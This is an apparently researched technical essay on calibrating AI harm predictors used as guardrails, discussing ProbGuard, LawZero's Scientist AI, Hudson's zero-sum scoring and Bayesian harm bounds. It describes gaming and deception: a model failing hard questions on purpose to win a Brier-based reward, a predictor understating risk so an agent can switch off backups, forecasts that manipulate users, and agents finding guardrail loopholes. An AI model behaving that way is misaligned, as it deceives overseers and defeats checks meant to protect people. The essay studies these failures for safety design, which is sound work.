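When trained on the Brier score alone, the model could get a nearly perfect reward by giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Training on the log score alone had the same result. A bonus for correctness helps only if it is large enough. If the model has a chance c of being right and reports it honestly, the expected value of correctness minus k times the Brier score is c − kc(1 − c). With k = 2, this is negative whenever c is below 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer at near-zero confidence gets about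 0. The model therefore gets more reward by failing on purpose on hard questions, which is where accuracy fell most in relative terms. With k = 1, the expected value is c², so trying always gets more reward than failing on purpose. The reward in the last row comes from an earlier method, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced.

Tan and colleagues also point out that the reward in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which is based on absolute difference, is not proper. Its target for the stated confidence blends whether this particular answer was right with the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. Blending weakens the push towards 0 or 1 but doesn't remove the error. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then about 15% for a wrong answer and 65% for a right one. The median of the targets minimises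 the expected absolute difference, so the model earns the most reward by stating about 15%, half the true rate.

A harm predictor has a simpler task because it forecasts an event outside itself. As long as its forecasts don't influence that event, the Brier or log score is enough, because the predictor can't improve its score by making its own answer wrong. Confidence in an answer isn't always a probability of harm, however. If a model answers "safe" with 95% confidence, the probability of harm is 5% only if "correct" meant, during training, that no harm followed. If it meant that an annotator agreed, the remaining 5% is the chance that the annotator would disagree.

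### Training on real outcomes

Several groups have trained language models to forecast outside events by *reinforcement learning*. For each question, the model writes several lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Once the outcome is known, a formula scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from Polymarket, a betting market on world events, and automatically generated questions. The two later studies by Turtel's group used questions generated from news articles. All three studies tested the models on questions kept out of training.

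| Study and reward | Model | Test questions | Brier score, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025, Brier | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215, 0.192 | 0.089, 0.054 |
| Turtel and colleagues, January 2026, log | Qwen3-32B | 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 |
| Turtel and colleagues, August 2026, log | GPT-OSS-120B | 965 from news | 0.186, 0.165 | 0.110, 0.043 |

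Calibration error fell by 39% to 61%. The Brier scores show that the models learned more than the overall rate of events. In the August test, 28.5% of the events happened, so always predicting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Polymarket's own prices were still better forecasts than the models', with a Brier score of 0.151 and an ECE of 0.043 on the 2025 questions.

A proper score doesn't guarantee calibration, because the learning algorithm can distort the score. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, takes the scores of all the attempts at one question, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) used GRPO with a log reward to train a model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The ECE on new experiments was 0.29. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it was 0.04, while accuracy at a 50%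 cut-off was almost identical. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed every reported probability to the lowest or highest value allowed.

A group of two attempts shows why. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and the attempts give estimates of 5% and 15%. Nine times out of ten, no harm follows and the 5% estimate scores 0.11 higher. The other time, harm follows and it scores 1.10 lower. On average, the 15% estimate is very slightly better under the log score. With only two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between their scores exactly 2, whatever its original size. The 5% estimate then scores 2 higher nine times out of ten and 2 lower once, so training pushes estimates strongly towards zero. The division has removed the extra penalty for a low estimate when harm occurs, which had kept estimates from falling. On Polymarket questions, the 2025 study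 found 39.3% of forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with the division, and 7.9% without it.

The choice among proper scores seems to matter less. In the August 2026 comparison of five rewards, the Brier-trained model had a marginally better Brier score than the log-trained one (0.1648 against 0.1653) but a higher ECE (0.057 against 0.043). A reward that concentrates on probabilities near 50% was clearly the worst, with an ECE of 0.095. The main comparison used only one trained model per reward, so the small differences could be due to chance. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, also from 2026, the forecasting company Mantic reported that training was more stable with the Brier score, possibly because its penalties are bounded.

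Limiting the penalty for a wrong forecast helps training but has a drawback for rare harms. Turtel and colleagues kept the log penalty manageable by raising every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1%. Forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million then receive the same penalty, so training doesn't teach a model to distinguish these risks, although a guardrail may need to.

These experiments show that training on outcomes can work, but their forecasts concerned news, markets and experiments, not the consequences of an agent's proposed actions. The events were also common. In August's 7,076 training questions, 27% of the events happened, giving about 1,900 positive examples. The same number of actions with a 0.5% risk of harm would give about 35. Designers can't solve this simply by generating more questions. *Curating the Future* found that training directly on forecasting questions generated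 from news made performance worse, and the questions became useful only after careful selection.

### ProbGuard, step by step

Huang and colleagues' ProbGuard estimates the chance that an unfinished response will turn out unsafe. Its training starts from 3,000 harmful prompts from three public safety datasets, PKU, WildGuard and SEval. A language model writes the first 5 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer to a prompt, then continues from that point 16 separate times, for up to 512 tokens each. A learned judge called CalibEval labels each continuation safe or unsafe. If it labels 5 of the 16 unsafe, the training target for that beginning is 5/16, or about 31%. Such a target is called a *soft* label because it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

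ProbGuard, itself built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, receives the prompt and a summary of the beginning. For each token so far, the summary blends the 50 candidates that the answering model considered most likely, weighted by their probabilities. This preserves information about what the model nearly wrote. ProbGuard outputs an estimate r, and training minimises the log loss against the unsafe share s:

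−[ s ln r + (1 − s) ln(1 − r) ]

This has the same form as the expected log penalty, with s in place of p, so its minimum is at r = s. It also equals the average log penalty over the 16 separate verdicts, so the soft label is a compact way to train on 16 yes-or-no labels at once.

When Qwen3-8B answered prompts from PKU, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.014 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 after ten tokens. The best competing stream monitor, a guard model that checks text as it appears, had 0.115 and 0.098. ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine combinations of three answering models and three datasets, and the best ECE in eight.

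Most of this advantage probably comes from the soft labels. Huang and colleagues trained another version on the same targets but gave it only the tokens that the answering model had written. On Qwen3-8B and PKU, this version was about as good as the full system, with a Brier score of 0.016 and an ECE of 0.018. Adding the probabilities of alternative tokens helped more when the answering model was Llama 3, cutting the ECE from 0.041 to 0.028. The other guard models in the comparison were built to classify text, and the test measured a quantity they had never been trained to predict.

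The good scores are for test prompts that were new but came from the same three datasets as the training prompts. Because all the training prompts were harmful, the results also provide little evidence about the ordinary requests that make up most of a deployed model's work.

The target also depends on the judge's opinion, which can be wrong. On PKU, CalibEval's labels matched the annotations 94% of the time, far more often than those of the large general models, but it still flagged 5.8% of the responses annotated as safe. If it makes the same error independently on 16 harmless continuations, it will flag at least one of them in about 62% of cases, and the target will average 5.8% when the true risk is zero. That error is too large for a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5%.

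Even with a perfect judge, 16 samples are too few to measure small risks. The lowest target above zero is 1/16, or 6.25%. If the true risk is 1%, all 16 continuations will be safe 85% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, 16 safe continuations are compatible with a true risk as high as 17%. Ruling out a risk above 0.5% at the same level would take about 600 safe continuations. A model can average over many similar beginnings and learn a small risk that no single target shows, but checking this takes just as much data.

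Sampling noise also limits how good ProbGuard's score could be. Estimates from 16 continuations typically differed by 7 percentage points from estimates from 128, or 0.005 when squared. A perfect predictor would therefore have scored about 0.005 instead of 0, and roughly a third of ProbGuard's 0.014 is noise in the targets.

### Correcting the numbers after training

An operator can sometimes correct a badly calibrated predictor without retraining it, by fitting a simple function that converts each predicted probability r into a better calibrated one. The operator fits this function to a set of actions with known outcomes that weren't used in training. Three such functions are common, and two of them work on the log-odds z = ln(r/(1 − r)).

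*Temperature scaling* divides z by a single number T. A value above 1 pulls every estimate towards 50%, which corrects a model whose estimates are too close to 0% and 100%. *Platt scaling* replaces z with az + b, so it can also shift all the estimates up or down. *Isotonic scaling* assumes only that a higher output should never mean a lower risk, and fits the best step function that never decreases.

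Forecaster C sorted actions as well as A but gave 0.1% and 5% where the true rates were 2% and 30%. A temperature of 1.77 raises 0.1% to the correct 2% but raises 5% only to 16%, and no single temperature corrects both. Platt scaling with a = 0.768 and b = 1.415 gives 2% and 30%, as does isotonic regression. Real predictors give many different outputs, so Platt scaling can still be wrong where the true log-odds aren't a linear function of the predicted log-odds.

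None of these functions can make forecaster B's single rating informative, but the choice of function matters for forecaster D, who ranked the riskier actions as safer. Isotonic scaling cannot reverse the order, so it merges the two groups and gives D the same forecasts as B. Platt scaling with a negative value of a would reverse the order and give D the same forecasts as A, but an operator who found a negative value should first suspect a mistake in the data.

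Isotonic scaling needs the most outcomes, and it can be dangerous when harms are rare. If the 500 lowest-rated actions in the correction set caused no harm, it assigns them all a risk of zero, though their true risk could still be 0.5%. A guardrail that multiplies the estimated risk by the possible loss would then allow these actions however large the loss. Setting a minimum for the corrected estimates avoids this. The minimum should depend on how many outcomes the operator has, and for 500 harmless actions a cautious choice would be about 0.6%.

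It is still unclear whether correction works better than training with a proper score from the start. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for a comparison using the same data, model and amount of computing. A developer could also combine the two by training the predictor on millions of cheap labels from a judge, so that it learns to rank actions, and then using a few thousand observed outcomes to set the probabilities. This would work only if the judge ranks actions in roughly the order of their real risk. It would also leave the estimates for blocked actions uncorrected, unless the outcomes included some from a random sample of those actions.

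## What does honesty require of a harm predictor beyond calibration?

A predictor can pass a calibration test while leaving out information it has. Forecaster A gave file edits and form submissions the same 2% rating, although the submissions were fifteen times as risky. Its ratings would be equally well calibrated whether it couldn't tell edits from submissions or could and rated them alike anyway.

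A predictor can also give a false answer and stay calibrated if its other errors cancel it out. Suppose an agent proposes to switch off a company's backups, and the risk of losing data is 90% given the evidence available to the predictor, but the predictor reports 2%. If it also reports 2% for 44 actions that carry no risk, the errors cancel, because one estimate is 88 percentage points too low and 44 are each 2 points too high. The 2% estimates are then perfectly calibrated as a group, and a guardrail with a 10% threshold lets the agent switch off the backups.

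A proper scoring rule penalises these errors only slightly. Adding them to A's thousand actions raises the expected Brier score by less than 0.001, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.0045 in a sample of that size. Someone who looked only at the score would have no reason to suspect the answer about the backups.

### An honest predictor can still be wrong

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". They explain that the prior, the class of models and the data determine each answer, and that no preference about the answer's effects influences it.

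An honest predictor can therefore be badly mistaken. If its data contain nothing about a new type of database, it may rate a deletion command at 1% when the true risk is 20%. It would be dishonest if it reported 1% to let the command go ahead when its evidence supported 20%, or reported 20% to get the command blocked when its evidence supported 1%, even though overstating the risk seems safer. Under this definition, extra caution belongs in the guardrail's threshold, where people can see it, and the estimate should reflect only the evidence.

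Tests can't fully establish honesty in this sense. Two predictors could agree on ten thousand test questions, yet one might depart from the evidence whenever an action would disable its own monitoring. LawZero therefore tries to secure honesty through the training data and process.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

People write to persuade, sell and entertain as well as to inform, so a model trained to continue their text learns what people say, which is often a poor guide to what is true. LawZero's remedy, *contextualization*, rewrites the training text so that "someone claimed X" and "X" have visibly different forms. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example that it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but false that it does.

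Bengio and colleagues give every training record one of two forms. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, and where and when. Almost everything on the internet, including claims in scientific papers, becomes a communication act. Whether such a claim is true is a *latent variable*, which the model never observes and has to infer from the data that the claim's truth would explain.

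Suppose a vendor's manual states that a command never deletes customer data. Before reading it, the predictor gives a 10% probability that the command does delete data. It also estimates that the vendor would make this statement 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the command deletes data falls only to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.6%

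If fifty websites then copy the manual, a model that imitates text assigns a higher probability to the command being safe. A Bayesian predictor that accounts for the copying keeps its estimate at 6.6%, because the websites would have copied the sentence whether or not it was true.

A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for each record. Whenever a record contains somebody's claim that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among these statements, and the predictor must give it a probability. The predictor is thus trained on factual questions even on subjects where nobody has recorded any facts, such as what people intend. In use, the guardrail queries the predictor with a factual statement, such as "this command deletes customer data within a day", and should receive the probability that the statement is true, rather than the probability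 that a person would say it.

This works only if the model can explain text more easily by facts than by habits of speech. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because one fact about a command can explain manuals, complaints and error reports, while habits of speech would require a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption to test. They also specify what the rewriting must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it.

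Contextualization may also help against deception by the agent under review. If the agent writes "a supervisor has approved this action as safe" into the predictor's input, contextualization labels the sentence as the agent's claim, so the predictor can assign a low probability to its being true. Bengio and colleagues expect this to provide partial protection, but not against an attack on the rewriting software itself.

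Existing language models learned from text without these labels. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data would lose the guarantees, but he thinks it is worth trying because it is much cheaper.

### Epistemic caution

The predictor's output Q only approximates the Bayesian posterior Pₙ. The most dangerous approximation error is near-certainty that the posterior doesn't share. For a chosen level ρ between 0 and 1, Bengio and colleagues count an answer as a failure if

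Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ

A predictor is *epistemically cautious* if, at every level ρ, the share of deployment questions it fails on shrinks to zero as training continues.

At ρ = 1%, an estimate of 0.3% is a failure if the posterior is 4%, but not if it is 0.8%. An estimate of 0.6% isn't a failure at this level even if the posterior is 40%, because only estimates below 0.5% count as near-certain, but it is a failure at ρ = 2%. Applied at all levels, the definition requires the estimate to be at least half the posterior, for risks above any fixed floor. A guardrail that allows actions rated below 0.5% would then allow only actions whose posterior risk is at most 1%.

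The proof of this property assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions it is asked in use. Caution follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the difficult part is achieving the convergence. Because the property concerns the share of failures, a predictor may still be overconfident on a few questions after any finite amount of training.

### Knowledge that the answers leave out

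Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder problem in a 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). A model may contain accurate information about a situation and still output what people would believe about it.

An agent might delete a customer table but leave the monitoring dashboard showing the old number of customers. A predictor that reads the raw disk activity could work out that the data are gone. But the people who labelled its training examples may have relied on the dashboard. If the dashboard was right in those examples, training would not have favoured predicting what happened over predicting what someone reading the dashboard would believe, as with the theories that harm "occurred" or was "recorded". A calibration test can't distinguish the two either if the testers use the same dashboard.

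LawZero replies first that separating claims from facts lets people ask about the data without asking what anyone would say about them. Second, the latent variables have names in ordinary language. In the usual version of the problem, a model's beliefs are somewhere among unlabelled internal quantities, and nobody knows where to look. In LawZero's design, "the table no longer exists" has to get its meaning from the same words that appear in millions of other records. Third, the predictor can reason through explicit statements and give each one a probability. An argument that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would make those probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises.

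Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, treats the predictor as answering "true", "false" or "unknown". He expects that with enough data and computing power, "true" and "false" would be trustworthy, but the predictor might still answer "unknown" to questions it could have answered. He considers this sufficient for safety because a guardrail can refuse whatever is unknown.

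Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio has the predictor judge a statement about the probability of harm instead. Whether the data will be lost may be uncertain today, but "the posterior probability that the data will be lost is below 0.5%" is already true or false, given the training data and the prior. A guardrail could allow the action only if the predictor is nearly certain that this statement is true. If the predictor's best estimate of the risk is 0.3% but it is only 70% sure that the posterior is below 0.5%, the guardrail would block the action.

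This limits how far a predictor can understate a risk. When the evidence supports a 90% risk from switching off the backups, a cautious predictor could report 45% but not 2%, and nearly any guardrail would block the action at 45%. But the limit depends on how the model interprets the words. If it has come to interpret "the data are gone" as "people would say that the data are gone", the predictor can be fully cautious about what people would say while assigning a very low probability to the table's deletion.

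Bengio said in the talk that he couldn't completely rule out such a drift in meaning. He suggested comparing the predictor's understanding of its variables with that of an ordinary language model. This would reveal gross errors, but an ordinary model learned from what people say, so it may well share the confusion that the check needs to find. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a model could hold beliefs it can't put into words and still meet their definition of caution, and they claim only to have reduced the problem.

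### When the report changes the risk

In *performative prediction*, which the discussion so far has left out, publishing a forecast changes the chance of the predicted event. If the guardrail blocks an action because of its harm rating, that doesn't make the rating wrong, because a harm predictor estimates what would happen if the agent carried the action out. But the rating can change the risk of actions that do go ahead.

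Suppose an agent is about to move a database, and the operator sees the predicted risk of data loss, q. The higher the figure, the more likely the operator is to make a fresh backup first. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the chance of a backup equal q. The risk is 10% with a backup and 60% without one, so

P(harm | report q) = 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.5q

| Report | Risk after the report | Expected Brier score |
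|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.600 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.239 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.300 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

A predictor that ignored its own influence would report 60%, the risk without a backup, and harm would then follow only 30% of the time. Only 40%, the solution to q = 0.6 − 0.5q, is *consistent*, meaning that it is still correct after the operator has reacted to it. A predictor that started at 60% and then kept reporting the harm rate that followed its last report would also approach 40%, moving to 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on.

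Reporting 100% would prevent the most harm, but it would be a false alarm, and operators who noticed that no harm followed nine in ten such warnings would probably stop making backups. Reporting 42.5% gives the best expected Brier score, but it is also slightly false. It lowers the risk a little further below 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the penalty for the error. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee honesty when the forecaster can influence the outcome.

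Here the incentive is weak and happens to reduce harm. Self-fulfilling predictions are more dangerous. Suppose an agent proposes to publish a bank's quarterly figures, and depositors can see the predicted probability that the bank will fail within a week. If the prediction is below 50%, they stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 90% chance of failing. Predictions of 10% and 90% would therefore each match the resulting chance of failure.

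Reports of 10% and 90% also have the same expected Brier score, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Across 100 such banks, a predictor that always reported 10% would see about 10 failures, and one that always reported 90% would see about 90. Both would be perfectly calibrated and neither would be expected to score better, although the first would lead to about 80 fewer failures. If a panic made failure 95% likely, a report of 95% would have a better expected score, 0.0475, so a predictor choosing its reports to get the best score would cause the panic. Bengio gave a similar example to 80,000 Hours, an election in which voters trust the AI so much that they elect whichever candidate it predicts.

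Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways a predictor could acquire this behaviour without anyone rewarding influence directly. It may learn to search among possible reports and pick the one with the best expected score. It may learn only from historical data, where influence was impossible, and then behave differently when its forecasts have effects. Competition can also select for influence. A regulator that tried two versions of the bank predictor and kept the one with the better record would keep the version that published 95%.

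### Removing the reward for influence

*Consequence-invariance* is LawZero's requirement that training never favour a predictor because of the effects of its deployed answers. It applies to the scoring formula, each model update and the choice of which saved version to keep, so it forbids the regulator's comparison. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its reports. The developer may add observations from deployment to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records, but may not use them to reward or select the current model.

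Most of the forecasting experiments train on past events, which meets this requirement fairly easily because a new forecast cannot change an old outcome. A guardrail that keeps learning from the results of its own published ratings does not meet it.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement, based on relabelling future events that are interchangeable under the prior. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In their example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast can shift the chance of a step to the right anywhere between 25% and 75%. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. If a predictor with this symmetry raises the chance of a step to the right at +3, it must raise the chance of a step to the left by the same amount at −3, so it can't drive the counter to +5 from every starting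 point. It could still drive the counter to 0, because the swap doesn't move 0.

The protection is therefore only as strong as the available symmetries. The paper calls this caveat critical but doesn't analyse it. The protection is probably weak in the bank case, because a world where the bank fails differs in many ways from one where it survives, and a sensible prior is unlikely to treat the two as symmetric. The plain rule against rewarding consequences still applies there, but it only removes the incentive to cause a panic and doesn't determine which of the two consistent reports to publish.

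### Choosing what to publish

LawZero's design treats publication as an action, so the predictor answers a separate question for each possible report q: "what would the risk be if the system published q?" This replaces the circular question "what is the risk, given whatever you are about to report?" Each of the separate questions has a single correct answer, which leaves the predictor nothing to choose. In the backup example, the correct answers are 60% for a report of 0%, 40% for a report of 40% and 10% for a report of 100%.

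Ordinary code around the predictor, called the *scaffold*, then looks for a consistent report. For the database it finds 40%. For the bank it finds 10% and 90%, and must select one by a written criterion that people can audit. If the criterion were lower predicted harm, it would publish 10%, which is true once published. Sometimes no report is consistent. If depositors reacted against the forecast, so that reports below 50% led to a 90% risk and all others to a 10% risk, every report would be wrong by at least 40 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold to publish the report with the smallest error, though withholding it seems more sensible when the error is that large.

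Fornasiere and colleagues also mention choosing the consistent report that commits least about the future. They favour this criterion because it ignores consequences, but that looks like a defect in a harm predictor. If committing least means staying closest to 50%, the criterion doesn't distinguish between 10% and 90%. If the consistent reports were 2% and 80%, the predictor would publish 80% and cause the panic. Choosing the report with the lower harm is safer, and the predictor can still be honest because the preference is written in the code, where someone can read it and object.

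All of this depends on correctly predicting what would happen after reports that the system never publishes. Fornasiere and colleagues describe ensuring that these predictions are correct as an open problem. As with blocked actions, the relevant outcomes are missing from the data. If an operator sees a report of 40%, nobody observes what would have happened after a report of 5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest building small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unknown whether a model would generalise from these situations to a run on a bank.

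### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is for the predictor to report the risk of each action the reader might take in response. In the database example, it would report a 10% risk with a backup and 60% without one. Neither figure depends on what the operator decides after reading it, so the circularity disappears.

But the predictor can now influence which action the reader takes. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, restated here in terms of harm. One repair method has a 50% risk of harm and another has a 75% risk. If the predictor reports both risks honestly, the user chooses the 50% method and the predictor's expected log penalty is 0.69. If it falsely reports 80% for that method and truthfully reports 75% for the other, the user chooses the 75% method. The predictor's expected penalty then falls to 0.56, because a 75% risk is easier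 to predict than a 50% risk. The false report is never tested because nobody uses the safer method.

A guardrail could create the same incentive. Blocking an action usually has a more predictable result than allowing it, so a predictor optimized only for its score would exaggerate the danger of any action with an uncertain outcome.

Hudson removes the incentive to steer users toward more predictable actions by scoring two predictors against each other. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero. A more predictable action raises both accuracies equally and leaves the scores unchanged. The user judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts. If one predictor falsely reports an 80% chance of harm for the safer repair and the other reports 50%, the user still chooses that repair, and the false report lowers its predictor's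 accuracy by 0.22 relative to the other's.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning that neither predictor could gain by changing only its own report, the user takes the best action and both predictors report its risk truthfully. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Misreporting the risk of an action the user doesn't take can't raise a predictor's score, but it doesn't necessarily lower it. If the user sometimes chooses at random among acceptable actions, truthful reports become the best policy for all of them.

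The experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately set up training to reward predictors for influencing a simulated user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the user chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. In models that had already learned to manipulate, zero-sum training with two differing predictions from the same model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than just removing the incentive.

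The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities, which no real harm predictor does. Hudson's experiments relaxed this assumption by randomly disabling parts of the network so that predictions differed. The method still worked, but two versions of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Acting on the more favourable forecast is also risky for a guardrail, because one underestimate is then enough to let a harmful action through. Hudson shows that with exactly two predictors, averaging their forecasts also works for users with ordinary consistent preferences. Averaging seems the better choice when missing a harm would have serious consequences.

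In a simpler arrangement, one model recommends an action and is rewarded for how good the outcome is, while another predicts the outcome and is scored with a proper scoring rule. This would work even if the models had different information. But someone would have to put a value on the outcome, and the recommending model would be the kind of goal-seeking system that LawZero wants to avoid.

### Does honesty survive inside an agent?

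A blog post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, argues that the design would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI and that it falls short in theory and practice. One version of the worry is that a model could develop goals without being rewarded for them. If a model is systematically wrong about the world, its errors could push events in one direction, much as a goal would. Bengio and colleagues answer with a theorem that bounds the chance of training a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't strongly favour them.

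The more practical objection is that anyone can turn an honest predictor into an agent. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, described asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then taking the action with the highest probability. Bengio agreed, and LawZero intends to build its own agent in roughly this way.

The system as a whole can be dishonest even if each answer in that process is honest. Suppose the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that a customer will sign a contract after reading each of twenty versions of a message, then sends the version with the highest probability. If that version misleads the customer, the predictor has correctly forecast that a deception would succeed, and the system has carried it out. The guardrail can stop this only if "the customer is misled" is one of the harm events it checks. Bengio and colleagues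 acknowledge that a system can be agentic even when its predictor isn't, and their guarantees don't cover the safety of such systems.

Bengio plans to train the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates harm as one network, so that the developer can discourage the agent from choosing actions whose harm estimates are uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that the fully adversarial case, in which someone else builds an agent to defeat the guardrail, is hopeless because no guardrail will be perfect. But LawZero plans for its guardrail to check other companies' agents, whose training LawZero won't control. Those agents may not be built to defeat the guardrail, but Bengio notes that one trained by reinforcement learning could find loopholes if it learned which actions the guardrail had rejected.

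Joint training must also preserve consequence-invariance. Companies usually improve agents by letting them act and rewarding good results, and Bengio and colleagues write that training the predictor this way would bring back the pressure their design excludes. Bengio proposes that the agent learn instead from records of what various agents did and what followed. These records can teach a model which actions tend to achieve a goal without rewarding it for the effects of its own answers. LawZero has not yet shown that an agent trained this way would be capable enough to compete.

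## What can be proved about the chance of harm when the true theory is unknown?

An honest predictor reports what its evidence supports, but the same evidence can support several theories that disagree about an action nobody has tried. Suppose an agent is about to delete an old project folder, and the harm event is that the company permanently loses data it needs. The records are consistent with three theories about the company's backups.

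| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm from deleting | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backups are reliable | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| The backups are patchy | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0045 |
| The backups are broken | 0.01 | 80% | 0.0080 |

The last column adds up to 0.0134, so the risk under the Bayesian posterior is about 1.3%. If the weights are right, that figure is calibrated, because across many companies with the same records, about 1.3% of such deletions would lose data. At this company, though, the rate is 0.1%, 5% or 80%. A guardrail with a 2% threshold would allow the deletion in all three cases, and if the backups are broken, about 80 of 100 similar deletions would destroy data.

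In February 2024, Bengio proposed a stricter rule in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which is to reject an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. He reasoned that the correct theory is among the plausible ones, so if none of them predicts major harm, the correct one doesn't either.

Bengio and colleagues proved theorems based on this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which they released in 2024 and published in 2025. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of the chance of harm is always at least as high as the right member's, while the average may be lower. Since some members are far less credible than others, the difficulty is deciding which members to include when taking the highest estimate.

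### When the data are independent

The first case assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory. It then uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. In the example, that is the "broken" theory, so the guardrail uses 80%.

Write τ\* for the true theory, τ′ for the selected one, x for the action and its context, and D for the data. Proposition 3.3 of the 2025 paper states that, with probability one, there is some number of observations after which it is always true that

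P(H | x, τ\*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ′, D)

With enough data, the true theory gets the largest posterior weight. Let w\* be its weight and h\* its probability of harm, and let w′ and h′ be the same quantities for the selected theory. The selected theory has the largest product of weight and probability of harm, so w′h′ ≥ w\*h\*. The true theory has the largest weight, so w\*h′ ≥ w′h′. Therefore w\*h′ ≥ w\*h\*, and dividing by w\* gives h′ ≥ h\*.

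Nobody knows when there are enough data, and reaching that point can take many observations. If the true rate of harm is 2% and a rival theory puts it at 1%, each observation raises the log-odds in favour of the true theory by only 0.004 on average. If the initial odds were 100 to 1 against the true theory, it would take about 1,200 observations to make them even.

A more serious limitation is that the proof requires the theories to make different predictions about the data. If two theories agree about every observation and disagree only about the new action, no amount of data will favor the true one over the other, and the proof fails. An agent can easily create this situation by trying something new.

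### When the data change

Proposition 4.5 drops both requirements. The observations may depend on one another, and the set may contain theories that the data will never separate, such as the theories that harm "occurred" or was "recorded". The designer chooses a number α between 0 and 1, ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it:

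I(α) = { theory n : wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) }

The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives. Let π be the weight that the true theory had before any data arrived, and δ the chance of failure that the designer will accept. If α is smaller than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(H | x, τ\*, D) ≤ the maximum of P(H | x, τ, D) over all theories τ in I(α)

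at every moment and for every action.

The proof works because evidence rarely counts strongly against the true theory. One divided by the true theory's posterior weight never rises on average, and a positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. So a true theory that starts with a weight of 50% has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 2.5%. Evidence can still strongly favor a false theory. Suppose the true theory gives an event a 5% chance, a rival considers it certain, and the event occurs. The odds shift by a factor of 20 against the true theory, and the shift is permanent if the two theories agree about everything afterwards.

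In the backup example, the guardrail keeps the "patchy" theory if α is at most 0.091 and the "broken" theory if α is at most 0.01. Setting α = 0.05 therefore excludes the "broken" theory and gives a bound of 5% for deleting the project folder. Setting α = 0.005 keeps that theory and raises the bound to 80%. The reliability of these bounds depends on π, the true theory's starting weight. If π is 50%, the chance that the bound fails is at most about 10% for α = 0.05 and about 1% for α = 0.005. If π is 2%, the chance of failure is at most 25% for α = 0.005, and there is no guarantee for α = 0.05.

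The next table compares the rules at a threshold of 2% for the same deletion and three other actions.

| Action | Harm if backups are reliable, patchy, broken | Average | Bound, α = 0.05 | Bound, α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a folder | 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% | 0.1%, allow | 0.2%, allow | 1%, allow |
| Delete the mail archive | 0.1%, 1%, 80% | 1.0%, allow | 1%, allow | 80%, block |
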